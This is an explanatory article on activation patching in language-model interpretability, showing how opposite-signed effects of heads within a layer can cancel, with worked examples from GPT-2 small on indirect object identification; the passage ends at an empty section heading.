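# How positive and negative effects cancel inside coarse intervention units

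## What does patching a layer, a group of heads or a position measure?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network carry out a particular computation. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces some of the new activations with saved ones, and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, and it has been used mainly on language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among its other names.

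Patching can overwrite a part of a model as large as a whole layer or as small as a single number. Overwriting a large part gives one figure for the combined effect of everything inside it. A figure near zero may mean that nothing inside matters for the task, or that several things do but their effects have opposite signs and cancel. Most of what researchers know about such cancellation comes from small language models, especially GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

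### The residual stream as a running sum

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers in sequence. Each layer consists of an attention layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Each of these two parts computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received.

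Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

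An attention layer's output is itself a sum. The layer contains several attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small, 144 in all). Each head assigns weights to the tokens up to the current one, and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results r₁, r₂, … into one long vector and multiplying that vector by an output matrix W. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut W into blocks, one block per head, and get the same answer:

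W · [r₁, r₂, …, r₁₂] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₁₂r₁₂

All twelve heads read the same stream, and none receives the output of another head in its layer. Patching the whole attention layer therefore replaces the total on the right of the equation, while patching one head replaces one term.

This sum is exact within a layer but does not extend to the whole model, because later layers compute different outputs when the stream changes. A normalisation step also divides the stream by its size before each layer and before the final matrix. Researchers commonly treat the last divisor as a constant. Under that approximation, each vector that a component adds to the final stream makes a separate addition to the logits.

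### One experiment on one task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To get the right answer, "Mary", it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. They generated such sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

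The logit difference has two properties that make it convenient. Anything that raises both names equally drops out, including whatever in the model registers that a person's name should come next. And it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed vector to the stream adds a nearly fixed amount to the score, whatever the other components are doing. (Probability and accuracy lack this second property, and can hide effects as a result.)

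TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, works through a patching experiment on eight such sentences. A typical clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which flips the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The mean logit difference, scored by the clean answer in both cases, is +3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. The values are symmetric because the corrupted set consists of the same eight sentences with the members of each pair swapped.

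The experiment then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt as far as the chosen place, say the residual stream entering layer 5 at the second name.
3. Overwrite the activation there with the saved clean one, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
4. Put the resulting logit difference on a scale from the corrupted score to the clean one: (patched + 3.55) / 7.10.

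A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Negative values mean the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name, and values above 1 mean it overshot the clean behaviour. TransformerLens' demo repeats this for every layer and position. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the second name recovers almost the whole difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, and patching the remaining positions has little effect.

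Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as in these steps, is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C produces the right output only when A and B are both correct. Noising A alone breaks the output, but denoising A alone repairs nothing, because B still has its corrupted value. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A repairs the output and noising A does nothing. A component can therefore give a null result (an effect too small to distinguish from zero) in one direction and a large effect in the other, even when no effects cancel.

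For noising, a component's contribution is the amount by which the score falls:

contribution = logit difference on the clean run − logit difference with the component noised

If noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the head's contribution is +1, meaning that it favors the right answer. If noising the head raises the logit difference to 4.5, its contribution is −1, meaning that it disfavors the right answer. Many published plots instead show the change in the score itself, so a helpful component appears with a minus sign.

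Ablation doesn't need activations from a matched second prompt. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They used mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their average over many sentences. These sentences had the same templates as the IOI sentences but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved information common to all of them, such as the fact that one of the names occurs twice.

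The effects a patching experiment can detect depend on which activations the researcher substitutes. In the TransformerLens contrast, both prompts call for a name, so a head that carries only the information that a name comes next has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes almost nothing. With a different corrupted prompt, the same head might prove indispensable, so a null result applies only to the contrast tested.

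### Direct, indirect and total effects

A component has a direct effect on the logits when its output passes through the residual stream to the final matrix. It has an indirect effect when later components take that output as input and change their own outputs in response. Ordinary patching measures the total effect, which combines the two, because the model recomputes everything downstream of the patch.

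These terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where they refer to something slightly different. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, applies them to the effect of the model's input. Its "indirect effect" is the part of the input's influence that passes through a given component. This is computed as the score on a normal run minus the score with the component set to another value, so it is the same quantity as the component's total effect defined above.

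Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate an attention head's direct effect from its other effects. They first run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and save the activations of both. They then rerun the IOI sentence with the head under study set to its value from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its saved IOI value, so that no other head can react to the change. The direct effect is the resulting change in the logit difference at the end of the model, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. The model recomputes the MLPs during this run, so the "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs and excludes only routes through other heads. To measure a head's effect on a target other than the final logits, such as the input to a later head, they add another run in which that target takes its value from the patched run and everything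 after it responds normally.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits for which patching whole components gives the same results. In the first, component A affects the output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B takes A's output as input and amplifies or cancels it. Only path patching can distinguish the two circuits.

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to every head at the final token. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the layer and then the head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads contribute positively. They are name mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text into the prediction. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased the logit difference, so those two contribute negatively. In the preprint *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the independent researcher Munigety reran the analysis on the same model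 with ordinary denoising, which measures total effects. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 were again the most helpful, and 10.7 was again strongly negative. (Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover.) The signs of these four heads, at least, do not depend on the direction of the patch or on which paths it affects.

### From coarse units to fine ones

Formally, a patch is a list of places in the model with a replacement value for each, and the list can be any length. The units in common use, ordered roughly from coarse to fine, are as follows.

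| Unit | What one patch replaces | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at a position | Everything the model has accumulated at one token by a given layer | 12 per token |
| Whole layer | The output of one attention layer or one MLP | 24 |
| Head group | The outputs of several heads together | 4,083 possible groups of two or more within one layer |
| Single head | One term in an attention layer's sum | 144 |
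| Neuron or learned feature | One number inside an MLP, or one direction that a separately trained network has picked out | 36,864 MLP neurons; the number of features depends on the trained network |
| Subspace | A chosen set of directions within a vector, which need not line up with neurons | No limit |

Separately from this ordering, the size of a unit also depends on how many positions it covers. A researcher can patch a head at one token or at every token at once. TransformerLens' demo patches attention layers and MLPs one position at a time, but it patches each single head across all positions to avoid a three-way grid of layer, head and position. Its head patches therefore cover less of a layer than its attention-layer patches do, but more positions.

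A researcher can also patch a head's queries, keys and values separately. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), patching in only the clean keys and values of one attention layer was enough to restore accuracy on a copying task.

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as those to the residual stream, then moving to finer units, and using path patching last to see which components interact. Starting coarse saves compute because each patch needs its own run of the model. On a 15-token prompt, a sweep of the residual stream takes 180 runs, while patching every head at every position takes 2,160. Mueller and colleagues likewise describe full layers as a common starting point for a researcher who does not yet know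 where in a model a computation happens, but they add that layers explain little by themselves because each has many roles at once. Munigety's study followed the usual order, sweeping over layers and positions before patching single heads at the final token. In contrast, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, began by patching all 1,152 heads one at a time.

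Starting with coarse patches works well when a patch has a large effect, because something inside the unit must be responsible and the researcher goes on to look for it. But when the sweep shows no effect for a layer, a researcher who follows this advice has no reason to look inside it and may wrongly conclude that nothing in it matters.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines how wrong labels in a prompt's examples override the meaning of the text in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Patching the MLP recovered 6.0% of the correct behaviour at layer 7 and −0.4% at layer 11, which the paper calls a "negligible contribution". That is a fair description of each MLP layer as a whole in this comparison, but it doesn't show what the thousands of neurons inside each layer contribute.

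The IOI task also gives a reason for caution about small effects that does not involve cancellation. TransformerLens' demo concludes from its sweep that the MLP layers matter little, apart from the first. Wang and colleagues also found that the model still did the task well after they ablated any single MLP other than the first. But when they ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the model could no longer do the task at all. Removing eleven MLPs might wreck almost any behaviour, so the result does not show that the MLPs do anything specific to IOI. It does show that a unit can matter even when patching it has no effect, because several units that look dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together.

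The effect of patching a coarse unit doesn't tell us the effect of each of its members. The heads of an attention layer each add a vector to the same residual stream, and the architecture allows one head to add roughly the negative of what another adds.

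## How can opposite effects inside one unit add up to almost nothing?

In an invented attention layer, three heads affect the logit difference and the other nine do nothing. Noising the three one at a time gives contributions of +1.2, +0.3 and −1.4. If these effects add, noising the whole layer lowers the logit difference by 1.2 + 0.3 − 1.4 = 0.1. GPT-2 small's clean logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, so a sweep over layers would show a change of about 3%, even though two of the heads each change the logit difference by more than a third.

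In a real model, the effects need not simply add. The general relation is:

effect of patching the unit = sum of the members' separate effects + interaction term

The interaction term is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained, so the equation holds by definition. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a more detailed version for noising, in which the interaction term is itself a sum with one entry for every group of two or more members. Three heads have four such groups (three pairs and one triple), and a 12-head layer has thousands. With only two members, A and B, there is a single entry:

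interaction = score with A noised + score with B noised − score with both noised − clean score

A positive value means B contributes more when A is noised, and a negative value means it contributes less. The same holds with A and B swapped. Anyone who needs only the total for a large unit can get it by subtraction. For a 12-head layer, that takes the clean score, twelve scores with a different head noised each time, and one score with all the heads noised.

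### How much survives the sum

The retained share measures how far the separate effects e₁, e₂, …, eₙ cancel:

retained share = |e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ| / (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|)

In the invented layer, the share is 0.1/2.9, or about 3%. A share of 1 means all the effects have the same sign, and a share of 0 means they cancel completely.

The share doesn't measure how large the effects are. Contributions of +0.012, +0.003 and −0.014 would also give 3%, even though no head in that layer matters, so the share is only useful alongside its denominator. The share also depends on how heads are grouped into members. Treating the second and third heads as one member contributing −1.1 raises it to 0.1/2.3, or 4%, and treating the whole layer as one member raises it to 100%. As long as the effects add, dividing the layer more finely can lower the share but never raise it.

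A low share does not require any mechanism that balances the heads against each other. Suppose that n members have effects of equal size and a coin toss decides each sign. The denominator grows in proportion to n. The sum in the numerator grows only like the square root of n, because most of the heads and tails offset each other, and its average absolute value is about √(2n/π) times the size of one effect. The expected retained share is therefore about

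√(2/(πn))

The retained share is roughly 0.23 for the 12 heads of one layer, 0.07 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and 0.014 for the 3,072 neurons of one of its MLP layers. Much lower shares are not rare. If the effect sizes vary a little, so that the sum can take any value, about one in seven 12-head layers would retain less than 5% by chance alone, as would almost half of 144-head units.

These figures are a baseline and probably overstate the cancellation in many real units. Real effects are often very unequal. If one head has an effect of size 1.2 and eleven have effects of size 0.05, the eleven can shift the total by at most 0.55, and the expected share retained is 0.69. Positive and negative effects are also not equally likely, because a model that does a task well must have parts that favour the right answer on balance. If each of many equal members has a 75% chance of helping, the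 share stays near 0.5 however many there are. Still, chance alone can explain a layer that retains a fifth of its members' effects, so a claim that its heads are tuned to offset each other needs evidence from what the heads do.

### Why exact zero is a coincidence and a null result is not

Statisticians working on causal inference met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells a 1976 example by Hesslow about contraceptive pills and thrombosis. The pills affect the risk of thrombosis directly, and they also lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. In a simple linear model, pregnancy is α times pill use, and thrombosis is β times pregnancy minus γ times pill use. The total effect of the pills is αβ − γ, which is zero only if γ equals αβ.

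Like the two routes from pill to thrombosis, the heads of a layer are parallel routes from the difference between two prompts to the difference in the score. The layer's net effect is zero only if one particular combination of real numbers equals zero.

Many causal inference methods assume faithfulness, meaning that such cancellations don't occur. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would require the coefficients to fall on a surface with no volume in the space of possible values. But an experiment can't establish that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is too small to detect. Some researchers therefore adopt a stricter assumption, λ-strong faithfulness. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that it requires every relevant correlation to exceed a threshold λ, because a finite sample gives only an estimate of the true value.

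Near-cancellation occurs far more easily than exact cancellation. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) calculates how much of the space of coefficients violates the stricter assumption. Under that assumption, each surface thickens into a slab with nonzero volume. In the simplest case, where every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the slab where a given coefficient is within λ of zero fills a fraction λ of the space. Cancelling paths add more slabs, and in the paper's simulations the total volume increased significantly with the number of cycles in the causal graph, meaning alternative routes between variables.

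Suppose the first two heads in the invented layer stay at +1.2 and +0.3 logits, and the third is equally likely to take any value from −2 to 0. The net effect is exactly zero only if the third head is at −1.5, which has probability zero. But if net effects within 0.2 logits of zero count as null, any value from −1.7 to −1.3 gives a null result, and the probability of that is one fifth.

The number of prompts limits how low the threshold can be. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs to measure the contributions of 26 heads on IOI, and their 95% confidence intervals ranged from ±0.007 to ±0.06. With eight pairs and the same variability, the intervals would be about eleven times as wide. For the most variable heads, they would extend more than half a logit in each direction, so eight pairs could not distinguish a net effect of 0.1 from zero.

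The argument from volume assumes that the coefficients are unrelated. But training adjusts all of a model's heads together and may set one to offset another, which would make near-zero sums more common than the volume of the slabs suggests.

### Members that share a layer

No head receives the output of another head in its layer, so noising one head cannot change what the others compute. Noising several at once therefore changes the residual stream by exactly the sum of the changes from noising each one alone. The same is true of the neurons in one MLP layer.

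Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading a vector that an earlier component wrote and adding its negative. Two heads in the same layer can't correct each other this way on a given token, because they read the same input and neither receives the other's output. If they push in opposite directions, each has learned its own response to that input.

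The direct effects of heads in one layer add up, apart from the final normalisation. Their total effects may not, because everything downstream recomputes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues relate the interaction between a component and the routes that bypass it to curvature, meaning how far the rest of the model departs from a straight-line function. The same algebra applies to two heads of one layer:

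interaction = −δ_Aᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_A and δ_B are the differences between each head's clean and corrupted outputs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the states between the clean run and the run with both heads noised. If the rest of the model is affine over that region (a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs), H is zero and the effects add exactly, however large they are. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger when the patches move the two outputs further.

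Prompt pairs that differ only slightly therefore tend to produce small interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by comparing noising with denoising, whose results for a single component differ by exactly that component's interaction with its bypass. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked the heads almost identically when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.92). When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51. On the same task in GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15.

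The retained share can differ just as much between denoising and noising. Four heads in layer 9 (9.0, 9.6, 9.7 and 9.9) belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues identified for IOI. With the three-name prompts, denoising gives all four a positive effect, so their retained share is 1. Noising gives them effects of −0.02, −0.47, +0.34 and +0.29, so the share drops to about 12%. Head 9.6, one of the name movers, goes from +1.09 under denoising to −0.47 under noising. This head helped in both Wang and colleagues' path patching and Munigety's denoising, but not under ordinary noising, which also lets later heads respond to its removal.

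### Members in different layers

In a unit that covers several layers, later members receive the output of earlier ones. Noising an early member alone also changes the later ones, and those changes count towards the early member's effect. Noising all of them together fixes the later members at their corrupted values, so the early member no longer affects them.

The sum of separately measured effects can be wrong even if every step is linear. Suppose that head A affects the logit difference only by passing a signal to a later head B, which uses it to raise the logit difference by 1. Noising A alone lowers the logit difference by 1, and so does noising B alone or both together. Both separate measurements are correct, but adding them gives 2 because it counts the same contribution twice. The interaction term is therefore 1 − 2 = −1.

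GPT-2 small contains many pairs like this. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and they depend on nine heads in layers 0 to 6 that detect the repetition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each head in one group and each head in the other. All 36 values were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503 logits.

The attention and MLP parts of one block count as different layers in some models but not in others. In GPT-2 small, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention layer has added to it, so in a unit made of both, the attention layer's output can change what the MLP does. In Pythia, the two parts receive the same input in parallel, so neither can affect the other.

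Interactions can make a unit's effect smaller than that of one of its parts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit at every position, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Noising the circuit alone caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit contribute +1.44 as a group while the circuit is intact, but −1.08 once it is noised, so noising them as well raises the logit difference. The change from +1.44 to −1.08 is the interaction term, −2.52. A statement that a group of heads helps or hurts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the rest of the model.

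### Where interactions come from

Normalisation is the one source that no unit escapes. The scale S by which it divides the final residual stream is proportional to the length of that vector. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what happens when ablating a head changes this scale to S′ and nothing else reacts:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

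If the right answer's logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of +0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost two-fifths of the head's direct effect. The scale usually shrinks when a head is removed, because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. Looking only at the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of that effect on average across many layers. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the phenomenon exists and not as a precise measurement.

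A change in scale affects the logit difference less than a single logit because the difference is a smaller number. A 2% change shifts a difference of 3.5 by 0.07. But the scale depends on everything that a patch removes, so the effect of patching one member of a unit depends on which others are patched with it. Two heads with direct effects of exactly +1.4 and −1.4 would still change the score slightly when noised together, unless the length of the residual stream happened to stay the same.

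Saturation can produce much larger interactions. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two names, and two earlier heads each raise the correct name's score by 3. The model converts scores into attention weights with softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1. The correct name gets a weight of 0.998 on the clean run, 0.953 with one of the earlier heads noised, and 0.5 with both noised. Noising either head alone lowers the weight by about 0.045, while noising both lowers it by 0.498, more than five times the sum of the two separate drops.

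This is a gradual version of an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising find different components, and the gates translate directly into interaction terms. Let a gate add 1 to the score when it is on:

| Gate | Noise A alone | Noise B alone | Noise both | Interaction under noising | Interaction under denoising |
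|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They sorted the connections in GPT-2 small into the three types on the IOI task, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little, but this was close to guaranteed, because they had classed a connection as OR when denoising found it and noising did not. The AND and ADDER results are better evidence that those labels describe something real. They also found that ADDER gates contribute considerably more to the output than the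 other two types, which gives some support to treating effects as additive as a starting assumption. They measured the size of each change but not its sign, so their results can't show which of these inputs oppose each other.

The additive approximation can still be quite inaccurate. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in factual recall, patching a window of adjacent MLP layers typically gave a peak effect at least 20% greater than the sum of the single-layer effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026)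 reports that IOI heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 show almost no effect when ablated one at a time but contribute substantially in pairs.

### Two cases where the sum gives the wrong answer

Direct effects and gates can combine so that the separate effects cancel but the joint effect does not, or the reverse. In both invented cases below, heads A and B are in the same layer and the clean logit difference is 3.

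In the OR case, head A directly raises the logit difference by 1 and head B directly lowers it by 1. Each head also sends a signal to a later neuron, which adds 2 to the logit difference if it receives at least one signal. In the AND case, each head directly lowers the logit difference by 1, and the later neuron adds 2 only if it receives both signals.

| | OR case | AND case |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 3 | 3 |
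| Score with A noised | 2 | 2 |
| Score with B noised | 4 | 2 |
| Score with both noised | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of separate effects | 0 | +2 |
| Effect of noising both | +2 | 0 |
| Interaction term | +2 | −2 |

In the OR case, the contributions are +1 and −1, and the retained share is 0. Adding them suggests that noising both heads would have no effect, but it removes two-thirds of the logit difference. Either head alone can keep the neuron on, so patching each head separately doesn't show what the neuron adds.

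The AND case is harder to spot in a sweep that starts with whole layers. Noising both heads together changes nothing, because it removes their two direct effects of −1 along with the neuron's +2. Noising either head alone lowers the metric by 1. The null result occurs because each head has a negative direct effect and a larger positive effect through the neuron. It does not come from heads with opposite signs, since both contributions are positive and the retained share is 1. Only patching the heads both separately and together would show this cancellation.

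## Does this happen in a real layer?

Attention layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a good place to look for cancellation, because it contains both a name mover head, 10.0, and a negative head, 10.7. In Wang and colleagues' path patching on IOI, these two heads had strong direct effects of opposite sign. The other name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in layer 9, and the other negative head, 11.10, is in layer 11.

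Heads 10.0 and 10.7 do nearly the same thing with opposite signs. Both attend mainly to the correct name, which gets an average attention weight of 0.59 from the three name movers. To test what a head writes when it attends to a name, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that token, and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, they ran the same test with the sign of the weights reversed, and the figure was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. So when both heads attend to "Mary", 10.0 raises its logit and 10.7 lowers it.

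The negative heads behave the same way on at least one other task. When the input to GPT-2 small is a string of 100 random tokens followed by the same string again, these heads lower the logit of the correct next token, while most of the other name-copying heads raise it.

Four more heads in layer 10 belong to the IOI circuit: 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10. Wang and colleagues call them backup name movers because they do much more of the copying once the regular name movers are removed. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Head 10.2 attends equally to both names and copies both, so much of its effect on the logit difference cancels within the head itself.

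### Adding up the heads

Wang and colleagues report no patch of a whole attention layer. TransformerLens' demo provides layer totals by another method, direct logit attribution, which splits up the score of a clean run without changing anything in it:

attribution of a head = (head's output at the final token) · (u_right − u_wrong) / S

Here u_right and u_wrong are the columns of the final matrix that produce the two names' logits, and S is the scale of the final normalisation on that run. Because S is the same for every component, the attribution of an attention layer equals the sum of its twelve heads' attributions, with no interaction term. (The layer also adds a constant bias vector, but its effect nearly cancels in the demo's average because each pair of names appears in both roles.)

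The demo also calculates the score from the residual stream after each layer, as if the later layers did not exist. The model cannot do the task at all until layer 7. Attention layer 9 then supplies almost all of the performance, and the score falls from there to the end of the model. The totals for the last three attention layers fit this pattern:

| Attention layer | Main helpful heads | Main harmful head | Attribution of the whole layer | Denoising the whole layer at the final token |
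|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.6, 9.9 | none | strongly positive | positive |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.7 | negative | not positive |
| 11 | none | 11.10 | negative | not positive |

By attribution, layer 10's total effect is negative and large enough that a researcher sweeping over layers would notice it, so this is not a case of strong effects adding up to almost nothing. But the total hides the helpful heads. Someone who knew only that layer 10 lowers the score would have no reason to expect one of the model's three name movers there.

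How much of the layer's activity survives in its total depends on sizes as well as signs. TransformerLens puts a number on one of the heads, noting that 10.7 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely. Since ln 7 is 1.95, this head alone takes away more than half as much as the whole model's final score of 3.55. If 10.7 were the only harmful head in the layer and the helpful heads added p logits between them, the retained share would be

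(1.95 − p) / (1.95 + p)

The layer would retain 59% of its heads' effects if p were 0.5, and 32% if p were 1.0. The helpful heads would have to add about 1.6 logits to bring the share below 10%. The demo plots the head and layer values but doesn't tabulate them, so getting exact shares for layers 9, 10 and 11 requires rerunning the notebook. Layers 9 and 11 probably retain a larger share than layer 10, because the largest attributions within each have the same sign.

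Eight prompts are also a small sample. Their individual logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, so a rerun on a few hundred sentences would give more reliable shares.

### Patching the layers

Attribution measures only what a component writes directly towards the logits, which can mislead when later components remove that output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. Attribution still counts the removed output as the earlier head's effect, although it never reaches the end of the model, and counts the removal as an opposite effect of the later head. In GPT-2 small, few components could remove the output of layer 10's attention, since only layer 10's MLP and layer 11's attention and MLP come after it. These components could still change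 the size of its effect.

Patching lets these later components respond. The TransformerLens demo denoised each attention layer at each position, and again layer 9 had a positive effect while layers 10 and 11 did not.

The symmetry of the eight prompts makes it possible to predict what patching should give if nothing later responds. On a corrupted prompt, a name-copying head copies the other name, so its average attribution, scored by the clean answer, changes sign. Restoring its clean output therefore changes the logit difference by twice its attribution. The demo's scale runs from −3.55 to +3.55, which is also twice the clean score. Ignoring small changes in the final normalisation,

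predicted patching result = attribution / 3.55

Head 10.7 should therefore have a value of about −1.95 / 3.55 = −0.55. A measured value closer to zero would mean that later components offset part of the harm. The same relation holds for a whole layer, so a layer with an attribution of −0.35 should have a value of about −0.1. That could be hard to distinguish from zero on a colour scale set by the strongest layers.

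Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, repeated the analysis on standard GPT-2 small as a baseline for a study of privacy techniques. They also found negative attributions for layers 10 and 11, but when they patched the layers, the two contributed "negatively or not at all". That wording doesn't settle whether layer 10's total effect is small enough to count as null. Because they used almost the same prompts as the demo, the agreement helps confirm the calculation but is little evidence about other sentences.

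Their paper also contains an example of an error that is easy to make with coarse patches. When they denoised the residual stream at the final token, the result stayed high after layer 8. They concluded that layers 9 to 11 barely change the stream in the direction that separates the two names, and described late layers as more like memory buffers. But in their own attributions, layer 9 has the largest positive value in the model, and layers 10 and 11 have negative values. Patching the stream cannot distinguish a late layer that does nothing from one that does a great deal, because once the clean stream is in place at the final token, the later layers compute roughly what they compute on a clean run, and the score returns to near its clean value whatever they contribute.

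### Head values that should not be added

Wang and colleagues tested whether each of the 26 heads in their circuit is necessary, and they report numbers for individual heads. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, then removed heads from the circuit and recorded the logit difference. The results for the heads in layer 10 were as follows.

| Head removed | Heads of the circuit already removed | Score before | Score after | Contribution |
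|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | +0.35 |
| 10.10 | all three name movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | +0.23 |
| 10.6 | the name movers and 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.65 | +0.23 |
| 10.2 | the name movers, 10.10 and 10.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 | +0.16 |
| 10.1 | the name movers, 10.10, 10.6 and 10.2 | 1.49 | 1.37 | +0.12 |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | −0.94 |

The heads' values can't be added to measure cancellation in this layer, because each row starts from a different state of the model. The backup heads were measured after the name movers were removed, when the backups do more than usual. Head 10.7 was measured with the name movers in place and the other negative head removed. Adding the values anyway would give +1.09 for the five helpful heads and +0.15 with 10.7 included, for a retained share of 0.15/2.03, or 7%.

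The last condition makes a large difference. Removing 11.10 alone gives a score of 3.13, removing 10.7 alone gives 3.27, and removing both gives 4.07. The table implies that the complete circuit scores 2.62, so the separate contributions are −0.65 for 10.7 and −0.51 for 11.10. Together they contribute −1.45, which leaves an interaction term of −0.29. Each negative head does more harm when the other is absent. Using −0.65 for head 10.7 would raise the layer's supposed total from +0.15 to +0.44 and its retained share from 7% to 25%. (The complete circuit's score is itself uncertain, since the main text of the paper implies 3.10. With that figure, the separate contributions shrink to −0.17 and −0.03, and the interaction grows to −0.77.)

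In the same test, name mover 9.6 has a negative contribution. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found a negative contribution for 9.6 in their noising results.

Those noising results are a better example of near-cancellation than anything known about layer 10. The four circuit heads in layer 9 had a retained share of only about 12%. It makes sense to add their values because they all come from the same experiment and starting state, but the sum leaves out the layer's other eight heads and any interaction. Yet by attribution, layer 9 is the most helpful layer in the model. So even for the same model and task, whether a layer's effects cancel can depend on whether the researcher measures direct or total effects.

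### A paired measurement in a larger model

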